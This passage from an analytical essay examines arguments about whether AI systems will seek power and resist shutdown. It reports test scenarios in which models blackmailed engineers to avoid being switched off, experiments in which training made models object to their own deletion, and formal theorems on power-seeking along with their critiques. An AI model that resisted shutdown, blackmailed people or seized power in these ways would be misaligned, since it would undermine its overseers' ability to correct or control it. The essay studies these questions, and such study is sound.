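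Hendrycks anticipates this objection and argues that competition is already eroding safety. His example is the move from IBM's 1997 chess program Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning, which performs better but which nobody fully understands. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines and nuclear power companies also compete, yet both industries became much safer because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has more uses, and that its inner workings are opaque. But they add that early breeders knew nothing about genes either and still got most of what they wanted, though they occasionally bred poisonous potatoes.

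However, a breeder can select only against what she notices. Plane crashes are easy to notice, but Hendrycks observes that an AI system that merely appears useful may sell as well as one that is. Boudry and Friederich consider whether a selfish system might hide its selfishness from its designers. They answer that it would have to be selfish already, so the hiding can't explain how it became selfish. This is a good answer about the origin of selfishness, but it doesn't address the entangled system, which isn't hiding anything. Its owners may know that it is hard to switch off and keep it because it runs the payroll. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could deliberately breed AI to be lethal.

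They also agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems, which would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money, might well come to strive for dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) discusses a new paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that draws a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. Boudry thinks the feral scenario is further away than they suggest. But he also finds it strange that people who worry about AI rely on instrumental convergence, which he considers contested, and say so little about selection, which is a proven way to make selfish creatures.

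Even successful domestication has limits. In the popular version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry notes that dogs still bite and cattle still fight for their lives at slaughter, because breeders began with wild animals and changed them only superficially. AI developers don't begin with wild animals, but they do begin with an enormous amount of text written by an evolved species.

### Motives from human writing

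A large language model first learns to predict the next word in text written by people, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant, which is called post-training. People write a great deal about wanting to live, including stories about computers that want to live. A model that has learned to continue such text might respond as though it wants to live when someone casts it as a machine about to be switched off. Machines could therefore acquire a desire for power from human writing, even if LeCun and Pinker are right that this desire is a product of evolution.

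One such behaviour appeared in fictional test scenarios, where models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and from other companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that the behaviour had carried over from other training, or that safety training had gaps and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the gaps were largely responsible. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat, while the tests gave the model tools and a job to do.

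Two of their findings suggest that the model was playing a stock character. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, further training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about the company's written principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

This doesn't establish that stories about badly behaved AI caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also greatly reduced misbehaviour with a small set of chats in which the model advises users on ethical dilemmas, but the success of those chats doesn't show that a lack of them caused the blackmail. The company publicly named internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation as the original source, as reported in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The research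 better supports the weaker claim that the behaviour came from pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of text about AI more directly, by training small models from scratch on different text. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including passages about evil film computers such as HAL. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The models then answered questions by choosing between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action.

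| Training text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked its answers at random would score 50 percent, so neither the 45 nor the 51 percent is good evidence that a model prefers power. The fall to 9 percent is much harder to explain by chance, and shows that what a model learns about AI can strongly affect what it chooses. Part of the difference survived post-training. With a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, and the ordinary model did so 34 percent of the time. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary model after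 post-training, so it would be too simple to say that training on bad examples of AI makes a model behave badly.

These experiments concern what models learn about AI. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, studied something closer to the human wish to survive. They trained five models on short dialogues that covered only what the model's "I" refers to. They removed anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement. One version of each model learned that it is its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and that it ends when no copy of them exists. Another learned that it is the process currently running, and others learned that they are their model family, their goal or their preferences.

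They then told each version that a maintainer wanted to end one of these things permanently, and that this would not affect how well the work got done. The models that identified with their weights objected to losing them 45 percentage points more often than before training, and those that identified with the running process objected to its termination 52 points more often. The models did not become more protective in general, and often grew more willing to give up the other things. Those that identified with their weights approved their own deletion 74 percent of the time when an identical copy would continue the work, compared with 18 percent when the replacement was an unrelated system.

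The dialogues contained no claim that ending is bad, and the scenarios gave the models no task-related reason to resist it. The models must have got that idea elsewhere, most likely from human writing, in which first-person speakers usually object to dying. Hao and Ho did not trace the source. The same models approved a pointless copy of themselves 53 percent of the time, up from 15 percent before training. If AI is to stay domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, its developers should watch for this preference.

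*When AI Says It Feels* (Chua et al., 2026) reports a similar result. After training on text containing claims of consciousness, models also expressed sadness about shutdown and a desire for autonomy, neither of which the text mentioned. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. The models seem to have learned these traits as a package, as we would expect if they learned them from people.

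Critics can reply that all of this is only talk. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and interprets this as an echo of how people write about survival. Crawford made the same point about an earlier set of multiple-choice tests. He wrote that a model trained mostly on human text might of course say it wants to survive, but that this isn't evidence it will secretly plan to. This is a fair objection to the results of Tice and of Hao and Ho, whose models only had to pick an answer. It is weaker for a model that can send emails, because if that model imitates a blackmailer, it sends the threat whether or not it wants anything.

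*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) relays a rival to the imitation account from the research group Palisade, which suggests that the behaviour comes partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks. This training often rewards a model mainly for reaching the correct final answer, so the model might learn to get around whatever stops it from finishing, including a shutdown. It would then be more like the coffee robot than a character in a story. Kutasov and colleagues' results count against this explanation for Claude, whose alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but other companies may train their models differently. It matters which explanation is right because better stories may well stop a model from imitating bad ones. They might also give it moral qualms about disabling its off switch, but it would still have a reason to avoid shutdown,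 because it can't finish its task once it's off.

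## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

Russell's coffee robot has one goal in a world Russell designed for it, so the example leaves open how many other goals would also give an agent a reason to keep itself running. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to answer this question mathematically. They also wanted to know whether worries about power-seeking simply come from treating machines like people, and they cite LeCun, Zador and Pinker on this point. The agents in their model have no evolutionary past and no human writing to imitate, but Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for more goals than giving them up is.

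### A robot at its dock

The theorems apply to a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in. The MDP starts without rewards. A reward function then assigns a reward to every state and represents the agent's final goal. Combining the same environment with different reward functions shows what agents with different goals would have in common. The theorems assume that each agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

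Suppose a household robot is at its dock. It can switch itself off for good or drive into the kitchen. From the kitchen it can reach the workshop or the garden in one step. It can move freely among these three places or stay in any of them forever, but it can't return to the dock. Switching off therefore offers one lasting outcome, and staying on offers three.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it with this formula:

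Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

We can calculate it in four steps:

1. Pick a reward function R and work out V*(s, γ), the highest total of discounted rewards that an agent could expect if it started in state s.
2. Subtract R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent is already there and can't change that.
3. Repeat this for many reward functions and take the average, which is what the E stands for.
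4. Multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. This factor turns the total back into something like a reward per step.

We draw the reward of each of the robot's states at random between 0 and 1. Once the robot is off, it collects the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. In the kitchen it can choose whichever of the three rooms has the highest reward, and the highest of three random numbers averages 3/4. So the robot's power is 1/2 when it is off and 3/4 when it is in the kitchen. With n rooms to choose from, its power would be n/(n + 1), so each extra room adds less than the one before. Nine rooms give a power of 0.90, and ninety-nine give 0.99.

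In this section, "power" has this technical meaning, and an action seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternatives do, whatever the agent's motive. The formula can give odd results. Under it, a person has the power to win the lottery because they could pick the winning ticket, even if they have no idea which ticket that is. For such cases, Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy in the formula with the best policy the agent knows.

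The amount of power also depends on which reward functions we average over. If we averaged only over reward functions that reward a robot for being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a comparison that holds whichever reward functions we start with.

### What "most reward functions" means

Suppose the robot's reward is 10 for being off, 5 for the kitchen, 2 for the workshop and 0 for the garden. This robot switches itself off. Now assign the same four numbers to the four states in every possible order, which gives 24 reward functions. The 10 belongs to the off state in 6 of them and to one of the rooms in the other 18. If the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, it switches itself off in those 6 cases and stays on in the other 18. Staying on wins in 3 cases out of 4, and it would do so with any four different numbers.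 (If the robot discounts the future, the share is lower, because its stop in the kitchen on the way to another room matters more.)

Mathematicians call such a set of reshuffled versions an orbit. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for most reward functions, they mean that in every orbit at least as many members support it as oppose it, so a tie is enough. They compare this to a vote in which every version counts equally, however unlikely anyone would be to build a machine with that goal. They acknowledge that in practice some versions may be more likely than others.

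Two of their theorems use this definition:

- **States with more options have more power.** Suppose one state offers everything that another offers, once we swap the names of some states, and perhaps other things as well. Then for most reward functions it has at least as much power.
- **Preserving options tends to be optimal.** Suppose an action opens up such a larger set of options, an alternative action opens up only the smaller set, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way. Then for most reward functions the action that opens up the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal.

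The theorem about preserving options has a short proof in the robot's case. When the robot is off, it can only stay in one state for ever, and it can do the same in the kitchen. If a reward function makes switching off strictly better than staying on, swapping the rewards of the off state and the kitchen makes staying on strictly better, because the robot can remain in the kitchen and collect what it would previously have collected while off. This swap pairs every reward function that favours switching off with one that favours staying on, and no two share a partner, so those that favour switching off can't outnumber those that favour staying on.

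The proof depends only on which states the robot can reach from which others. This counts against the suspicion that the whole idea rests on projecting human instincts onto machines. But the optimal agents in the theorem also lack the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit that matters to Thorstad, because their reward function contains everything they care about and they always do what serves it best. Any scruples they had about robbing a bank would already have to be in the reward function.

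Real environments in which one set of options contains an exact copy of another are hard to find, so Turner and colleagues prove a result with weaker conditions for agents that care about their long-run average reward. For any one state where such an agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to settle elsewhere if several other such states are available. Models often represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost waits on the player's left and going left ends the game, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

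Seeking power can be a detour, so the theorems are not true by definition. Someone who only wants to get home doesn't benefit from driving to the airport first, even though they could reach many more destinations from there. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but with random rewards, north-east is optimal twice as often as north.

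Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their results apply to optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, whereas real agents usually see only part of their surroundings and rarely behave optimally. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that results which rely on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which was meant to cover a wide range of both. Even where the theorems apply, they don't make power-seeking inevitable, since 6 of the 24 reward functions make the robot switch itself off.

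### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and shows that it is enough for an agent to be retargetable. Roughly, this means that changing the agent's reward function, or some other setting, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. More precisely, suppose there are n ways to reshuffle the settings, each of which turns any setting that makes the agent choose from a small set of outcomes into one that makes it choose from a larger set, and suppose the reshuffled settings are all different. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings make the agent choose from the larger set as from the smaller one.

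For the robot, n is 3, because we can swap the reward for being off with that of any of the three rooms. The theorem therefore gives the ratio of 18 to 6 that we counted, whereas the vote in the 2021 paper guarantees only that staying on doesn't lose. We can also apply it to robots that make their choice in other ways:

| How the robot picks one of the four outcomes | Reward functions for which it is more likely to stay on |
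|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 18 of 24 |
| Picks the lowest reward | 18 of 24 |
| Picks at random and ignores the rewards | 24 of 24 |
| Always switches itself off | 0 of 24 |

The robot that picks at random stays on three times out of four, although it doesn't want anything. By the technical definition it tends to seek power, but few people would find that worrying. So the theorem shows how common a behaviour is across settings, and we need other evidence to know whether anything like a motive causes it.

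Retargetability also requires some competence. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the reward for keys or swords. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will fetch a sword from one of them if swords earn more than keys. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can teach a system many tasks. They thought the agents of 2022 were harmless because those agents couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes, not because they lacked an incentive.

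In the same game, whether "most" agents live or die depends on what the theorist chooses to shuffle before counting. Suppose the player will die unless it first climbs down a ladder, one of five possible first moves. If we attach the rewards to the moves and shuffle them, another move has the highest reward four times out of five, and the player dies. If we attach the rewards to the outcomes that can follow, most reward functions favour climbing down and staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent less worrying, but also less useful, if developers can redirect only its immediate actions. This is reasonable, because companies want AI systems to bring about results.

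### Goals that training leaves open

Developers train a system rather than choosing its goal by shuffling rewards, and training rules out many goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals that remain. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal.

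An example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent could have learned to pursue the coin or to reach the end of the level, since both goals fit its behavior in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that a trained agent is in a situation unlike any it has met, where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards of the new states had no effect on training, so we can reshuffle them and the resulting goals will still fit the training perfectly. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states the minimum is again 3/4, and with 99 it is 99 percent.

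They list six simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely these are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- From the new situation, the agent can't reach any state that it visited in training.

The assumption about negative rewards matters a great deal because, in this model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. Suppose the robot loses 1, 2, 3 or 4 points for being off, and each of the three rooms has a different one of the remaining numbers as its penalty per step. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.9. Counting from its first step, the robot loses at most 4 points in all if it switches off. If it stays on, it loses at least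 10, even if it finds the room with the smallest penalty at once. So the robot switches itself off in all 24 cases. Developers often subtract a little reward for every step to discourage delay, and an agent that came to dislike each further step might prefer to shut down.

Krakovna and Kramar's own example also casts doubt on the assumption of a random pick, because it shows that a trained agent can have an unintended goal without having a random one. By their definition, the compatible set includes goals of reaching any arbitrary spot in the levels where the coin was moved, since the agent never saw those levels in training. The agent instead kept following the simple rule that had worked in training, though its designers had intended a different one.

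### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues proved something about shutdown and would need a further argument to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since an agent may avoid being switched off without trying to disempower humanity. He points out that shutdown avoidance helps to answer people who say we could simply switch off a system that was trying to disempower us, but doesn't explain why the system would be trying to do that. He adds that power in the technical sense is compatible with any goal, since an agent might put itself in the best possible position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

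Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with a discount factor close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they don't prove it, and they admit that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power means disempowering others. Keeping options open can also lead to considerate behaviour. They expect an optimal robot to tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, similarly doubts that disempowering humans would preserve an agent's options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

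A defender can reply that humans operate the off switch, so an agent that wants to be sure of staying on must limit what people can do, at least a little, as the coffee robot does when it locks the kitchen door. This connects the theorems to power over humans, but only a modest amount. A model with a single agent and nobody for it to overpower makes it hard to tell how much power an agent would want.

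An older theorem is closer to what Thorstad asks for. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) discusses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent agent divides its resources among the regions of the universe and adds up how much it values the state of each. The agent is willing to drain a region of resources if it is indifferent to that region, and prefers to do so if the resources are more useful elsewhere, which is very bad for any humans living there. But the conclusion depends on that indifference, and Thorstad thinks the model mostly restates familiar questions about trade-offs between values.

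He also suggests that engineers could use the counting argument to their advantage. Suppose they replace shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it, and each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the robot's house still has three rooms, we have 13 rewards to shuffle, and the highest falls in Dreamland in 10 of 13 cases, or about 77 percent. By the reasoning that made most robots stay on, most robots will now go to Dreamland and stay there.

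Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. They can accept the result, in which case the danger has an easy remedy. Or they can reply that any sophisticated agent would see the ten states as much the same and value them similarly. But then the number of states no longer matters, so they can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

The second answer is the better one for a defender. People mostly train AI systems to achieve things in the outside world, such as making coffee or profits, and all ten dream states are equally useless for these purposes. If we treat them as a single outcome, staying on is again the better choice 3 times out of 4. But Thorstad is right that the defender then has to say which differences between states an agent is likely to care about. No theorem about MDPs can provide that assumption. The objection therefore seriously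 weakens the theorems as evidence about AI, but it weakens the informal argument less. The coffee robot would stay out of Dreamland because there is no coffee there, and even a robot whose goal was to count sheep would need a computer to do it on, which somebody might switch off.

Thorstad's most general objection is that reshuffling an agent's values tells us little about how it will behave, or might easily have behaved. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, and 18 of them rank a crime highest, the same 3 in 4 as for the robot. But Thorstad didn't get his values by a random shuffle, and adding more crimes to the list would hardly make him more likely to commit one. In the same way, he argues, an intelligent system with a decent capacity for learning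 values and reasonably good training could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad makes the related criticism that Turner and colleagues assume too little about the people who build AI. He argues that if we know nothing about the designers' choices, the theorem shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this claim needs its own argument.

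Krakovna and Kramar's result is the best available reply, because it counts only goals that training has failed to rule out. Examples of good behaviour, however many, directly constrain a system's goal only in the situations that came up in training. But the reply assumes that the system's goal is picked at random from those that remain. Thorstad rejects this assumption, and the CoinRun agent supports him. It gives less support to his expectation that the values that carry over will be good, since the agent consistently pursued something its designers didn't want. To predict what a trained system would do about its off switch, we need to know what kinds of rules networks carry over into new situations, which researchers can learn by experiment but not by counting permutations.

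Thorstad's 2024 paper also makes a less convincing complaint, which he calls the wise fool problem. He argues that theorists treat AI as clever enough to overpower humanity, but model it with simple tools from reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate even for human thought. However, an optimal policy describes only what an agent does, and the agent might arrive at that behaviour by very sophisticated reasoning. The model does leave out the possibility that a more thoughtful agent would have different goals or revise the ones it had.

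### Turner's own reservations

Alexander Turner, who led both the 2021 and the 2022 papers, has since criticized the earlier one, mainly because it treats reward as what a trained agent wants. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust a network's weights. Turner and Tadepalli already warned in the 2022 paper that these adjustments change how the network behaves in new situations but don't guarantee that it will pursue reward there. A system rewarded for solving mathematics problems might have learned useful habits of calculation without coming to want reward.

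Turner later wrote that the 2021 paper makes this mistake very strongly, and he added disclaimers to it. He considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He prefers the 2022 paper for explaining concerns about power-seeking to machine learning researchers, because it might at least apply to realistic training. He also still finds it informative about agents that choose between actions by their outcomes. But he was reluctant to publicise even that paper, because he feared it would reinforce conventional worries about machines that maximise utility, and he thinks those worries are subtly misguided. By September 2024 he had become less pessimistic about technical alignment, and he attributed most of the risk he still saw to misuse.

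His reservations don't affect the proofs, but they do affect what we can cite the proofs for. In the 2021 paper, "most reward functions" means most goals that an optimal agent might have, not most rewards that developers might use in training. Readers can easily confuse the two and conclude that most systems trained by reinforcement learning will resist shutdown, but that conclusion requires a separate account of how training turns rewards into goals. Krakovna and Kramar only assume such an account, and one of their assumptions is that the system learns a goal in the first place.

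## How far an agent would go for power

An agent can want more power and still refuse to do something terrible to get it. Turner and colleagues' theorems count the goals for which keeping options open is optimal, but they don't measure how much an agent would give up to do so. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He admits that he sometimes compromises his scruples, but he wouldn't abandon them, even for a large gain.

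Let G be the value an agent expects to gain for its other goals by taking power, and H the value it expects to lose, by its own standards, because of the harm it does in the process. The agent takes power only if G is greater than H. If power is useful, G is above zero, but a catastrophe requires G to exceed H even when the harm is the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Russell's coffee robot goes so far so easily because it cares only about coffee. Harm to people doesn't count as a loss for it, so H is zero.

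Gallow adds a more mundane reason for restraint in *Instrumental Divergence*: pursuing wealth or power takes time and may fail. Some defenders answer that a superintelligent system would find resources easy to acquire, like Carlsmith's cheque across the street. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small already assumes something about the agent's desires. This objection goes a little too far, because a more capable agent needs less time for most things and is less likely to fail at them, whatever it wants. But greater ability doesn't make an agent more willing to violate its scruples, so the easier it becomes for an AI system to gain power, the more its restraint has to come from H.

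### How badly misaligned an agent must be

Defenders usually argue that H will be too small in some AI systems because developers will deploy misaligned ones. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned because it has an undesirable goal, but nobody has to fear it. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent assigns far too little disvalue to some form of human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, an agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the disempowerment of humanity.

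Suppose a medical AI system could cure 5,000 diseases if it seized control of the world. Suppose also that the correct values are a loss of 1,000,000 for disempowering humanity and a gain of 100 for each cure.

| System | Loss from disempowerment (H) | Gain from 5,000 cures (G) | Seizes control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | No |
| Each value wrong by 10 percent | 900,000 | 550,000 | No |
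| Catastrophic underweighting | 1,000 | 500,000 | Yes |
| Rapid swamping | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Yes |

These numbers leave plenty of room for error, which supports Thorstad's point that misalignment need not lead to catastrophe. But the second row assumes that errors are small and affect every value about equally. A designer can make a much larger error simply by forgetting to include a value, which in effect sets it to zero. Thorstad quotes an example from Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given everyone alive tumours so that it can test its drugs.

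Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals, and describes several cases. One agent was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he thinks such examples often depend on very simple systems, and none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. As systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, he expects their goals to go wrong less often and less badly, as happens with people.

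Thorstad also draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. In a language agent, a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model works out a plan, and software carries out the plan and updates it in response to feedback. Language models show a good understanding of morality, so they are less likely than the tomato agent to exploit a badly worded goal. To illustrate this, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and said its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

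This is a good answer to the worry that a machine would take Russell's instruction literally, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model would act. Thorstad's question strongly hinted at the right answer, and GPT-4o had no laboratory, no deadline and nothing to gain from the tumours. A model could recognise that an act is wrong and still do it. The Claude models that blackmailed fictional engineers had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including much about why blackmail is wrong. A more informative test would give a model tools and a task that it could finish sooner by doing harm, without mentioning the harm.

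Broader training doesn't settle the question either, because developers can't give a system a real chance to take over the world and see what it does. They have to hope that restraint in small matters carries over to very large ones.

### Desires drawn at random

Thorstad relies on training to give AI systems decent values. Gallow instead grants defenders that an agent's desires could be anything, and asks what we could still predict. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of his paper, he considers an agent called Sia, which assigns a number to every way the world could go. He draws these numbers at random, independently of each other and with the same average for every outcome. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value.

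For any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But when there are more than two, some are more likely than others to be the act Sia most prefers. Gallow finds three such biases.

The first favours acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different outcomes, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so its expected value is rarely very high or very low. Gallow shows that when the random values follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes, and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. If Sia must choose among these three acts, and they share no possible outcomes, it picks them about 38, 33 and 29 percent of the time, respectively.

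Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose it will later choose between A and B, and we offer to change its desires so that it will certainly choose B. If it accepts, it gets new desires and B, and if it declines, it keeps its old desires and can choose either A or B. Each of these three futures is equally likely to be the one Sia likes best, and two of them require it to decline, so it keeps its desires two times out of three.

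The third bias favours acts that leave more choices for later, for much the same reason that the robot at its dock usually stays on. If Sia cares only about which of ten prizes it gets, and can either take the first or wait and choose among the other nine, it waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow thinks these biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. A plan to eliminate humanity would depend on how people responded, so it might leave a lot to chance. A world without people might also leave Sia with fewer choices. Besides, an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

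He also denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. A Sia that commits to a complete plan in advance will probably start by playing, because most of the available plans start that way. This is a fair counterexample to any claim that Sia will always favour survival, but the game is peculiar because the safe option ends Sia's choices, whereas usually it is death that ends them.

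A reader of the draft raised a more serious problem. Gallow shows that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans, but instrumental convergence concerns what the best plans have in common. Suppose Sia can bring about any of 10 final states if it gets to work at once, or any of 90 others if it first builds a better tool. Sia is as likely to prefer any given plan without the tool as any given plan with it. But its favorite of the 100 states will be among the 90 nine times out of ten, so it will usually build the tool. Gallow agreed that having more plans is an advantage, but he replied that powerful plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger in the reader's example. This makes his doubts about technology and resources less secure than his summary suggests.

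Other readers objected to the way Gallow draws desires. Because the strength of each desire is drawn independently, Sia might love one future and hate another that differs from it by a single paperclip. No company is likely to train an agent like that. One reader argued that the only sensible way to draw goals at random is to draw them from those that real training produces, and that we have no obvious reason to expect these to be dangerous. If so, the objection applies as much to defenders who rely on random goals as to Gallow. His paper ends by calling for more empirical work on what AI systems will want.

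### When options can't be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. He also assumes that an agent's goals are random, but he doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. If one option allows every lottery that another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than not. Extra money or computing power might widen the range in every direction, because it helps with whatever the agent wants to do. In that case, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the more powerful option and accept at least a small risk to get it.

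Most real options, however, give an agent more of one ability and less of another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options and also predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares the ability to rule out one outcome with the ability to make one more likely. Suppose there are ten outcomes. The first ability lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving each of the others at about 8 percent. The table gives the expected value of each ability to two agents.

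| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Unless we know something about their goals, we can't say which of these abilities counts as more power in a sense that predicts their behaviour. This is a problem for the thesis, which was supposed to let us predict what agents would do without knowing their goals.

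The problem largely disappears when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for achieving any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. How much an agent would risk for such power depends on how good its present prospects are. Suppose it values its best outcome at 1, near-absolute power at 0.99 and a failed attempt at 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.50, it will make the attempt when its chance of success is above about 51 percent. That threshold rises to about 96 percent if its prospects are worth 0.95, and falls to about 5 percent if they are worth 0.05.

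Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He expects it to be much less informative about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and a bid for power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life. He also considers agents that are averse to power-seeking itself. If we know nothing about an agent, he suggests, we have no more reason to expect this aversion than an attraction to power. That seems fair, but developers who train a system to respect its limits are trying to make the aversion more likely, so the two are equally likely only if that training has no effect.

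Someone can have near-absolute power without anyone else losing power. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest once people want different things and won't defer to each other. So whether an AI system would have to take such power from us depends partly on how far its goals conflict with ours.

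### What a safe plan costs

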